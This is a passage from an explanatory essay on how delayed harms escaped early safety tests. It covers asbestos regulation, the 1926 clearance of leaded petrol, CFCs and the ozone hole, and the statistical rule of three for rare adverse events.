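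Britain's next rules, in 1969, limited factory air to two million asbestos fibres per cubic metre. Officials set the limit without considering lung cancer or mesothelioma, and the epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that level. Britain tightened its limits in the 1980s, after a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had worked in an asbestos plant for a few months and developed mesothelioma at 47. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993 and France in 1997. Britain adopted a ban in 1998, and it took effect in 1999. The European Union also agreed a ban in 1999 and gave member states until 2005 to comply.

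### Why the early rules seemed to work

Asbestosis depends heavily on how much dust a person breathes, so new cases should fall when a factory installs better ventilation. The remaining dust still causes cancers, but they appear much later. The table applies the typical latencies to someone who first breathed asbestos in the year of each British measure.

| First exposure | Measure that year | Lung cancer appears | Mesothelioma appears, on average |
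|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | First dust rules | 1951–1956 | 1971 |
| 1969 | Numerical dust limit | 1989–1994 | 2009 |
| 1999 | Complete ban | 2019–2024 | 2039 |

An official reviewing the 1931 rules in 1950 would therefore have had almost no information about the cancer risk under them. The rules probably prevented some cancers, but nobody could have said how many. They may also have made cancer more visible later, because a worker who escaped asbestosis at forty could live long enough to get mesothelioma at seventy.

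In 1964, only 33 years after the first rules, researchers presented a follow-up of workers from the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory and suggested that the special dangers of the job might have been "completely eliminated". By the time anyone can measure the harm from a given level of dust, factories have usually become cleaner, so a company can say, much as Murray did in 1906, that the evidence comes from dustier conditions and no longer applies. It takes another 20 to 40 years to find out whether that's true, and by then the company can say the same thing again. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna".

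The factory figures also left out the people in the most danger, the insulation workers who handled the finished products. After a manufacturer refused him access to its records, the American doctor Irving Selikoff used union records to study these workers. Of 392 with at least twenty years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. In the 1980s, workers at British plants still pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party as proof that the job was safe, although anyone who had died or was too ill to attend would have been missing.

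### Deaths after the ban

British mesothelioma deaths are a clear example of committed harm. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) records 50,472 deaths from 2001 to 2022, 2,255 in 2023 and a provisional 2,146 in 2024, which makes almost 55,000 since the 1999 asbestos ban. The disease typically takes at least thirty years to develop, so someone first exposed after the ban would not normally fall ill until about 2029. Nearly all of those who died must therefore have inhaled the fatal fibres before the ban, most of them between 1950 and 1980.

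Mesothelioma deaths averaged 2,508 a year from 2011 to 2020 and have since started to fall. The Health and Safety Executive points to the end of very heavy exposure in industries such as shipbuilding, and to studies of lung tissue showing that people inhaled much less asbestos from the 1970s onwards. The ban is too recent to be the reason. The agency expects the decline to continue through the 2030s. In the early 1970s, when the new dust limit was coming in, mesothelioma killed only about 250 people a year, so anyone who judged the danger by that number underestimated it by a factor of ten.

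A Dutch study from 1999 estimated that the Netherlands would have 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030, at a cost of 67 billion guilders. It estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of them and saved 41 billion guilders, but would have come too late for the other 18,600 or so. The study was done for Greenpeace, and any such estimate depends on what builders would have used instead of asbestos.

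### The American ban

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban. The chemicals law of the time required the EPA to use the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection, and the court held that the agency had to support its choice with substantial evidence. The judges did not think asbestos was safe, but they ruled that the EPA should have started with the mildest option and weighed the costs and benefits of each one before concluding that only a ban would be adequate.

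This test is very hard to pass when the harm is delayed. To show that labels or dust controls would not be enough, the EPA would ideally have needed data on people who had worked under those controls for decades. When Canada challenged the French ban, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body instead put the burden on the ban's opponents. In 2001 it upheld the ban, partly because nobody had demonstrated that "controlled use" of asbestos worked.

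Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA issued a rule banning several uses of chrysotile, which Gelman (2026), in *Asbestos at the Fifth Circuit*, describes as the only type of asbestos still imported and used in the United States. The rule gives companies staggered deadlines and doesn't cover asbestos already in buildings. Under the Trump administration, the EPA said it would reconsider the rule but dropped the plan three weeks later, according to E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*.

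Chemical companies' trade associations challenged the rule as too strict, and a union and several public health groups challenged it as too weak. The case went to the Fifth Circuit again. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (opinion by Judge Engelhardt, 2026), the court dismissed every challenge on 19 November 2026 because none of the groups had proved standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled it to sue.

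The asbestos rule therefore remains in force, but the judges never decided whether it was lawful. Earlier in 2026, another panel of the same court struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*. A company that can prove the asbestos rule injures it might do better than the trade associations did, if it can still find a way to challenge the rule in court.

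### What explains the delay?

Scientific uncertainty is a reasonable excuse for failing to act on the cancers in the early decades. Before Doll, nobody had measured the lung cancer risk well, and before Wagner, nobody had firmly tied mesothelioma to asbestos. But uncertainty doesn't excuse the weak enforcement of the 1931 rules, which dealt with a disease that the government's own inspectors had measured. Nor does it explain why Britain began compensating people for asbestos-related lung cancer about forty years after Germany did.

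There was also a real dispute about whether white asbestos was less dangerous than blue. It is less likely to cause mesothelioma, but the studies of white asbestos that the Health and Safety Executive cites found more than 500 excess lung cancer deaths and 55 mesotheliomas, so anyone who defended it by counting only mesotheliomas missed most of the deaths.

Companies hid evidence. Besides the attempt to suppress Doll's study, the industry held two unpublished American reports of excess respiratory cancers in mice. This probably slowed recognition that asbestos causes lung cancer. Concealment explains much less of the continued use after 1960, because Deane, Merewether and Price, Doll and Wagner had all published their findings by then.

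The argument that asbestos had no substitutes was stronger in 1900 than in 1970. *The asbestos times*, in Works in Progress, explains that asbestos caught on because the crowded cities of the late nineteenth century burned easily. A 1919 estimate was that it could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s. That is about 2,100 deaths over two decades, slightly fewer than mesothelioma caused in Britain in 2024 alone, though asbestos must also have prevented deaths in ships and homes. But some American oil refineries were using mineral wool instead by the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. Gee and Greenberg blame their slow spread partly on industry cartels and partly on the low price of asbestos, which did not include the cost of the illness it caused.

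Asbestos seems to have stayed in use mainly because the people who could have stopped its use did not have to pay for the harm at the time. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers, who would have had to pay the claims, were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed that the work was harmful. British officials, who would not have had to pay, had looked into the risk in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to take further action. The asbestos company Turner Brothers paid the widows of men with asbestosis about £1 a week, while its profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965. Switching to a safer material in 1950 would have cost a company money that year, but the mesotheliomas this prevented would not have appeared until around 1990. In 1994 Turner Brothers arranged to pay up to £1 billion in asbestos claims, long after most of the exposure had taken place.

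## What did the 1926 clearance of leaded petrol establish?

In January 1926 a committee of seven American experts reported that they saw no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. Their evidence came from 252 men, and those who worked with the fuel had typically done so for about two years. Oil companies went on selling it for decades. Most of the mistakes were made after the report. The study was careful for its day, and the committee was frank about how little the study could show.

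### Why did companies want lead in petrol?

An engine gets more work out of petrol if the piston compresses the fuel and air more before the spark. With the petrol of the early 1920s, this made the mixture burn too violently, which drivers heard as a knock. Charles Kettering, president of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, described the search for a remedy in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Iodine stopped the knock at a concentration of about 3% and aniline at about 2%, but neither was available in large enough quantities. Benzol also worked, but had to make up about 40% of the fuel. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, worked at about a thirteenth of 1%. Kettering thought it would allow engines to be at least 50% more efficient than existing ones.

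This was a considerable benefit when the US government was worried about its oil supply. Frank Howard, who spoke for the company at the same conference, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God".

### The deaths and the conference

Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and concentrated tetraethyl lead soon began killing the men who made and mixed it. *This Day in Labor History* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019) reports five deaths in less than a week at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey in October 1924. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports seven there, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton, Ohio. Some victims became deranged, and newspapers called the product "looney gas". Thomas Midgley, the Ethyl company's vice president, admitted that the company had at first watched its workers for the ordinary signs of lead poisoning, which did not appear until a man was already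 seriously ill.

The company suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, held a conference on 20 May. Everyone there accepted that the concentrated compound was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether the diluted fuel and its exhaust were.

The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson calculated that a person in heavy city traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead a day, and cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. A month earlier, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead a year. Because lead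 builds up in the body, Aub wanted proof that the fuel was safe before it went back on sale.

Robert Kehoe, a physiologist who supervised the health of the company's workers, put the burden of proof on critics of leaded petrol. He promised that the company would stop selling it at once if anyone showed that it was an actual hazard, but objected to discarding such a useful product "on the basis of opinions".

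Kehoe's point was reasonable, because nobody had yet shown that the diluted fuel had poisoned a driver or a passer-by, and a government that banned every product some expert distrusted would ban many good ones. A Pennsylvania official added that a committee could hardly study the fuel if nobody was using it. But requiring proof of harm before a ban protects people only if someone is looking for the harm. Henderson told the conference that the company had asked him and other scientists to investigate in 1922, then dropped the idea when they insisted on working independently.

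### How the committee studied the fuel

The conference wanted an answer by 1 January 1926, from a study paid for only with public money. J. P. Leake, the government doctor in charge of the study, realised he could follow newly exposed people for only a few months. He therefore looked for men who had already been using leaded petrol, and found them in Dayton and Cincinnati. Doctors examined most of the men in October and early November 1925.

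They tested the men's faeces for lead and their blood for stippled red cells, which contain dark specks and can be a sign that the body has absorbed lead. The table shows the blood test results, from the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

| Men examined | Number | Share with definite stippling |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 | 12% |
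| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 12% |
| Garage and petrol workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 | about a quarter |
| Garage and petrol workers handling leaded petrol | 57 | nearly half |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | over 90% |

The method was careful. Each man got a random number, and with few exceptions the doctors and laboratory staff who examined him did not know what he had been exposed to. Technicians examined a blood sample under the microscope for 90 minutes before declaring it free of stippling. The factory workers served as a check that the examination could detect lead poisoning, and the doctors found 14 cases among them, half of them slight.

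They found no convincing case of lead poisoning among the 134 men who used leaded petrol. The most worrying case was a night worker who filled 50 to 70 cars in a poorly ventilated garage and probably had the heaviest exposure of anyone in these groups. He complained of drowsiness, twitching and pins and needles, and his field of vision had narrowed. But a hose had splashed two quarts of leaded petrol over his face twelve days earlier, he was breathing exhaust fumes, and two months after the accident he was driving a lorry without difficulty. Leake saw no evidence that lead was to blame. That was a fair reading, though one man's history could not rule lead out.

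The garage workers had clearly absorbed some lead. Those who handled leaded petrol excreted more lead than those who handled unleaded, and the committee thought the fuel was the probable cause. The diluted fuel's contribution is hard to determine because 19 of the men had also spilled the concentrated fluid on themselves.

The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided it contained no more than about one part of tetraethyl lead in 1,300 and states regulated its sale.

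### What the study could not show

The committee wrote that the absence of poisoning "holds good only for a period of this duration", meaning two years. Its sample was also small. If one man in a hundred developed recognisable poisoning within two years, a group of 134 would still have about a one in four chance of containing no cases.

All the subjects were men, and nearly all were fit enough to work. As with thalidomide, a longer study of the same kind of people would have missed the most important victims, in this case children.

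Another weakness of the comparison was that both groups of drivers worked in Dayton, so they breathed much the same street air. If leaded exhaust had been contaminating that air, it would have reached both groups, and the difference between them would have understated the harm. There was little such exhaust in any case, because leaded petrol had never made up more than 5% of sales in Dayton or Cincinnati. According to Kovarik, about 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

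Leake's team also tested ten laboratory workers in Washington who had no known exposure, and found some lead in every sample. The committee took this to mean that a little lead was normal. Aub had told the conference that it was not. He had found stored lead in the bones of only seven of 26 amputees, and most of the seven turned out to have been exposed to it. If ordinary Americans were already contaminated, a man with no more lead than they had could still carry far more than his body would naturally contain.

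The committee anticipated some of these problems. It warned that widespread use might create conditions very different from those it had studied, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause poisoning in susceptible people, or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress to fund further study.

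### Who did the follow-up?

A second conference unanimously adopted the report on 19 January 1926. Filling stations soon displayed signs saying "Ethyl is back". Sparks mocked the signs in *Ethyl Gas* (1926) on behalf of the workers who still had to make and mix Ethyl.

LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* states that the government ignored the call for further independent study. It also states, wrongly, that nobody at the time understood stippling as a warning sign. The committee treated stippling as a sign of lead absorption and asked for follow-up partly for that reason.

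Research continued, but industry had a large role in it. *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use*, by Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak, describes studies that their laboratory at the University of Cincinnati had carried out since 1924, with reports to the Ethyl company in 1925, 1927 and 1928. Kovarik writes that as leaded petrol became more profitable, the industry financed scientists who were willing to support it. *Round and Round It Goes* says that the lead industry, and Kehoe in particular, dominated American lead research after the early 1920s.

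The Public Health Service had no power to ban the fuel, so it drafted rules for the states. One would have required the distributor to choose at least 40 men who mixed the concentrated fluid and send the results of their regular medical examinations to the Surgeon General. These examinations were a sensible way to watch for the poisoning that had killed workers in 1924, but they would not have detected harm to children living beside a busy road.

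A two-year finding could therefore serve as permission for decades. The clearance had no end date, unlike an approval that lapses unless renewed, so the company never had to return with evidence about longer exposure. Critics had to prove harm, while the best-known laboratory working on the subject reported to the seller. Nriagu (1998) argues in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that Kehoe's demand for proof led to a system in which the lead industry regulated itself.

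Kehoe need not have been dishonest for this to happen. Suppose he sincerely believed the exposure was harmless and kept comparing exposed workers with other Americans. As traffic spread lead everywhere, the comparison group would have become more contaminated too, and his results might have kept looking reassuring. Measuring the same towns every few years with the methods of 1925 would have been more likely to reveal the rise.

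### The evidence against leaded petrol

In a 1965 paper, Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged the common belief that nature and industry each supplied about half of the lead people took in. According to Caltech, he estimated that Americans carried as much as 100 times the lead of their preindustrial ancestors. The estimate showed that the healthy-looking people in earlier comparisons were a poor guide to how much lead a human body contains without pollution, though it didn't show that anyone was ill.

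The EPA proposed its first health-based limits on lead in petrol in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the agency read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm, nearly the reverse of Kehoe's rule. Lead was known to disrupt the production of haem, the oxygen-carrying part of haemoglobin, particularly above 40 micrograms per decilitre of blood. The EPA treated this as an early step towards the nerve damage that occurs at higher blood lead levels. The evidence was still thin, and the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists who would support it in public.

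In 1979 Herbert Needleman, an American doctor, published much stronger evidence of harm to children. He measured the lead in their shed milk teeth, which reflects several years of exposure, whereas lead in blood mainly reflects recent exposure. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests, although none of them had obvious lead poisoning. Before Needleman's work, according to PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead*, researchers had thought of lead poisoning as a short-term problem that doctors could easily treat.

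The harm was hard to see in any one child. If lead lowers a girl's IQ from 104 to 101, her teacher won't notice and her doctor has no reason to test her. Lead also causes no signature disease like those that revealed the harm from thalidomide and DES. Researchers have to compare many children and rule out poverty as the cause of any difference, since poor children tend to have both more lead in their bodies and other disadvantages.

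A national health survey then linked petrol to the lead in people's blood. In the late 1970s, the average blood lead level in the population fell as American refiners used less lead. This correlation doesn't prove causation, and people were also getting less lead from other sources, but similar declines followed in other countries. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, a New Zealand case study, concludes that removing leaded petrol was probably the main reason for the recent fall in blood lead.

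### The end of leaded petrol

Rich countries phased out leaded petrol first, sometimes replacing the lead with additives such as MTBE, which later polluted groundwater. In 2002 the United Nations launched a partnership that aimed to end sales worldwide by the end of 2008. Algeria, the last country selling leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Many small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel.

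*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes lower intelligence and behavioural problems in millions of children, and early deaths from heart and kidney disease in adults, to leaded petrol. Calculating the total IQ loss requires estimates of how much lead each generation absorbed in childhood, how much of it came from petrol, and how much a given amount lowers IQ. The total can therefore be very uncertain even if the evidence of harm is strong.

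Some of the harm is also still to come. Lead doesn't break down, so what settled beside roads can stay in the soil for children to swallow or breathe in as dust. *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) cites research that found a high correlation between lead in city soil and lead in the blood of children who lived there.

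## How did CFCs pass the safety tests of their day?

The tests checked whether CFCs were poisonous or flammable, and under ordinary conditions they are neither. The harm took place in the stratosphere, which begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up, through reactions that nobody connected with CFCs until 1974. A longer test would have helped with DES but not with CFCs, because exposing guinea pigs to the gas, even for decades, would not have revealed its effect on the ozone layer.

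### A safer refrigerant

A refrigerator cools food by evaporating a fluid inside the cabinet and condensing it again outside. In the 1920s that fluid was usually sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride or ammonia, all toxic. Methyl chloride was especially dangerous because its faint smell made leaks hard to notice, and it killed several people in Chicago late in the decade.

In 1928 General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, gave the problem to Thomas Midgley, who had earlier found that tetraethyl lead stops engine knock. His team tried compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, which most chemists expected to be poisonous. The first guinea pig to breathe one was unharmed, but the next batch killed the animal. Midgley later recalled that the team had five bottles of one ingredient and an impurity in four of them had produced phosgene, a poison gas. He thought the team would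 have given up if it had opened one of those four first.

In 1930 Midgley demonstrated the new refrigerant to the American Chemical Society by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. This was weak evidence of safety. Underwriters' Laboratories, an American safety-testing organisation, produced better evidence by exposing guinea pigs to the common refrigerants, and published its results in 1933.

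| Refrigerant | Concentration in air | Exposure | Effect on guinea pigs | Flammable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 0.5–1% | about 5 minutes | death or serious injury | no |
| Ammonia | 0.5–1% | about 30 minutes | death or serious injury | yes |
| Methyl chloride | 2–2.5% | about 2 hours | death or serious injury | yes |
| CFC-12 | up to 20% | about 2 hours | no apparent injury | no |

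These results were correct. If a refrigerator leaked a kilogram of CFC-12 into a closed kitchen of 30 cubic metres, the gas would make up about 0.7% of the air. Doctors later learned that much higher concentrations can disturb the heartbeat, and a flame can turn CFCs into toxic gases. But CFCs were far safer in a home than the refrigerants they replaced, and drug companies later used them as the propellant in asthma inhalers.

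### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, which damages DNA and can cause skin cancer. CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂), once the two most widely used CFCs, reach this ozone in stages.

First, CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere. The hydroxyl radical, a reactive molecule, breaks down many other gases there by pulling off a hydrogen atom, but CFCs have no hydrogen. They also barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), they circulate for decades without breaking down or reacting with other chemicals.

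Some of the air near the ground then rises into the stratosphere over several years, mainly in the tropics, and carries the CFCs with it. CFC molecules are heavier than air, but winds mix the atmosphere so well that this hardly matters.

High in the stratosphere, there is less ozone overhead to block the strongest ultraviolet light. That light splits the CFC molecules and releases chlorine atoms (Cl), which then react with ozone:

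Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen. In the second, the ClO reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming more ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine, which can then react again. The net result is O₃ + O → 2O₂. This removes an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that could have helped to form another. By the usual estimate, one chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, even though it spends most of its time there bound in compounds that don't attack ozone, mainly hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate.

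The 2022 international ozone assessment gives the atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11 as 52 years and that of CFC-12 as 102 years. Atmospheric lifetime is the time a quantity of gas takes to fall to about 37% of its starting amount. About 37% of the CFC-11 and 60% of the CFC-12 that people sprayed from aerosol cans in 1974 were therefore still in the air in 2026.

CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, so they didn't catch fire or damage people's lungs. The same stability let them last long enough to reach the ozone layer and harm it. A less stable gas would have broken down near the ground, where rain would have removed most of its chlorine.

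### The prediction of 1974

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had invented a detector that could find CFCs at less than one part in ten billion. He took one on a voyage from Britain to Antarctica in 1971–72 and found CFC-11 in the air all the way. In 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that its presence posed "no conceivable hazard". They were right about poisoning, since the concentration was less than a billionth of the concentration of CFC-12 that guinea pigs had survived.

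Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, noticed from Lovelock's measurements that the air held roughly as much CFC-11 as industry had ever made, so nothing near the ground could be removing it quickly. He and Mario Molina looked for where it would eventually break down. They concluded in a June 1974 paper that ultraviolet light would release chlorine from CFCs in the stratosphere and that the chlorine would destroy ozone.

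Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. In 1975 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. Robert Kehoe had made a similar promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier. The US government announced a ban on most CFC aerosols in 1977 without waiting for that evidence. The European Environment Agency notes that this was several years before most of Europe acted. The ban was fairly cheap because spray cans could use other propellants, but it did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning or foam. World production was rising again by the mid-1980s.

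The European Environment Agency says that the hazards of both asbestos and CFCs took people by surprise. That is much fairer to the makers of CFCs than to the asbestos industry, at least before 1974. Asbestos workers were visibly ill in 1898. In 1930, by contrast, nobody knew that chlorine could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, and no instrument could have detected traces of CFCs in the open air. But someone could have asked earlier where millions of tonnes of an almost indestructible gas would end up.

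### Why did nobody predict the ozone hole?

In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported their measurements of ozone above Halley, an Antarctic research station. The average for October, in the southern spring, had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200. Dobson units measure all the ozone overhead, and 100 units equal a layer of ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure (NOAA, 2026).

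Satellites had been passing over Antarctica the whole time. In NASA's figures, the lowest reading of the year fell from 194 units in 1979 to 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. The scientists later said that NASA's software had kept the low readings but flagged anything below 180 units as a probable error, contrary to a popular story that it threw them away. In 1984 they noticed a cluster of flagged readings over Antarctica and compared it with data from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone but turned out to be wrong. The NASA team was preparing to present its results at a conference in August 1985 when Farman's paper came out.

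Flagging strange readings was sensible, because scientists had never seen ozone below 220 units before 1979 and instruments sometimes fail. NASA's mistake was leaving the flagged readings unexamined for too long. The British group had far less data, but its measurements from the same place went back to 1957, so it could see the decline.

The models of the time had predicted nothing like this. US National Academy of Sciences reports estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions continued.

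| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The official forecast was therefore becoming more reassuring while the ozone hole was growing. The models predicted a slow loss, greatest at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, but about a third of the springtime ozone over Halley had gone, most of it from much lower altitudes.

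The models left out chemistry on the surface of clouds. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air cold enough to form clouds in the stratosphere. On the cloud particles, the two compounds that normally keep chlorine out of action react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which destroy the ozone. Molina and Rowland's second reaction frees little chlorine at that height because there are few free oxygen atoms. Instead, two ClO molecules join, and sunlight breaks up the pair and frees the chlorine.

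Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and measurements from research aircraft in 1987 provided strong evidence that chlorine was causing the hole. The modellers had identified the right chemical eleven years before the hole was discovered, but they badly underestimated what it would do. A world model for an AI certificate could fail in the same way, by including a danger but leaving out the conditions that make it severe.

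### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, and included the phrase "precautionary measures" in its preamble. The first version only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, but governments soon tightened it.

| Agreement | Limits on CFCs in rich countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
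| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

The original cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up. Only about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air and 1% of the CFC-12 breaks down each year, and in the late 1980s emissions were several times larger than these losses, so halving emissions would only have slowed the build-up.

The Montreal Protocol made correction fairly easy. It legally requires a scientific assessment at least every four years, whereas the 1926 committee on leaded petrol could only urge further research. If an assessment's results are bad, members can speed up the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covers without each country ratifying a new agreement.

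The Protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which made it harder to profit by staying out. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. A Multilateral Fund also helps them meet their obligations, according to *Expanding the Watch* from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Every country has now ratified the Protocol, and WMO says the treaty has ended more than 99% of the production and consumption of the substances it controls.

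Industry's cooperation also helped. In March 1988, after an international panel had found ozone losses outside Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It was keeping a promise it had made thirteen years earlier, a year after Molina and Rowland's paper.

Manufacturers first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These contain hydrogen, so most of the gas reacts with hydroxyl radicals and breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. HCFC-22, the most common, lasts about 12 years in the atmosphere. But HCFCs still contain some chlorine, and countries are phasing them out too under the treaty. Their successors, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to ozone.

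Because HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, they are a common example of regrettable substitution, the replacement of one harmful product with another. The label is a bit harsh, since CFC-12 warms the climate several times more, kilogram for kilogram, than the HFC that replaced it in most refrigerators. In 2016 the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs too. WMO counts 164 parties to the amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

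### Emissions that nobody had reported

The Protocol relies on countries to report how much they produce, and they had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues found that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast as in the preceding decade. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

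A second study, in 2019, used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Emissions then fell sharply. Some of the illegally made gas is presumably still in the foam and will leak out over the coming decades.

Air monitoring works well for CFC-11 because the gas has no significant natural source and lasts long enough to reach distant stations. Even so, the rise in emissions went unpublished for about six years, and there were too few stations to locate the rest of the emissions.

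Other emissions are within the rules. The Protocol exempts feedstock, the chemicals that factories convert into other substances. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that this exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the study put the actual figure at about 3.6% and found that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, when experts had expected it to shrink. Together, these figures would make today's leaks about nineteen times what the treaty's assumption implied for 2000.

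### When will the ozone layer recover?

The next full assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme is due at the end of 2026. Its executive summary is already out, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the last full edition, from 2022, gave the following dates for a return to 1980 ozone levels if current policies continue.

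| Region | Expected recovery |
|---|---|
| Antarctic | around 2066 |
| Arctic | by 2045 |
| Rest of the world | by 2040 |

More recent estimates put recovery a little later. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) says that researchers expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s. Reimann and colleagues estimate that feedstock leaks at current rates would delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. That implies recovery in 2066 without the leaks, not 2040, so they seem to measure recovery differently. The length of the delay is therefore more informative than the date.

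The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of recovery. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025), while NOAA ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years. Chlorine levels hardly change in a year. The 2026 hole was large because the polar vortex was unusually strong, and it would have been larger still with the chlorine levels of 2000. Chlorine levels are a better measure of recovery. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, measured against the levels before the hole appeared.

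Skin cancer can take decades to develop, so some of the people CFCs have harmed will not fall ill until after the ozone layer has recovered. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years among people who were then children.

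## How large and how long must a test be to find a delayed harm?

Suppose a company gives a new sleeping pill to 1,500 people and none of them develops liver failure. The pill might still cause liver failure in one user in a thousand, because at that rate a group of 1,500 would have no cases about 22% of the time. The size of the risk a test can miss depends on how many people take part, how long researchers follow them, and how common the illness is without the drug.

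### The rule of three

If each person has a probability p of coming to harm, the chance that one person escapes is 1−p, and the chance that n people all escape is (1−p)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

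p ≈ 3/n

None of the 1,500 people who took the sleeping pill had liver failure, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 3 in 1,500, or one in 500. If the true risk were higher, a trial of that size would find no cases less than 5% of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. A surgeon with 60 trouble-free operations can rule out only a complication rate above about 5%. The results for the 134 men in the 1926 study of leaded petrol could rule out only a risk of poisoning above about one in 45.

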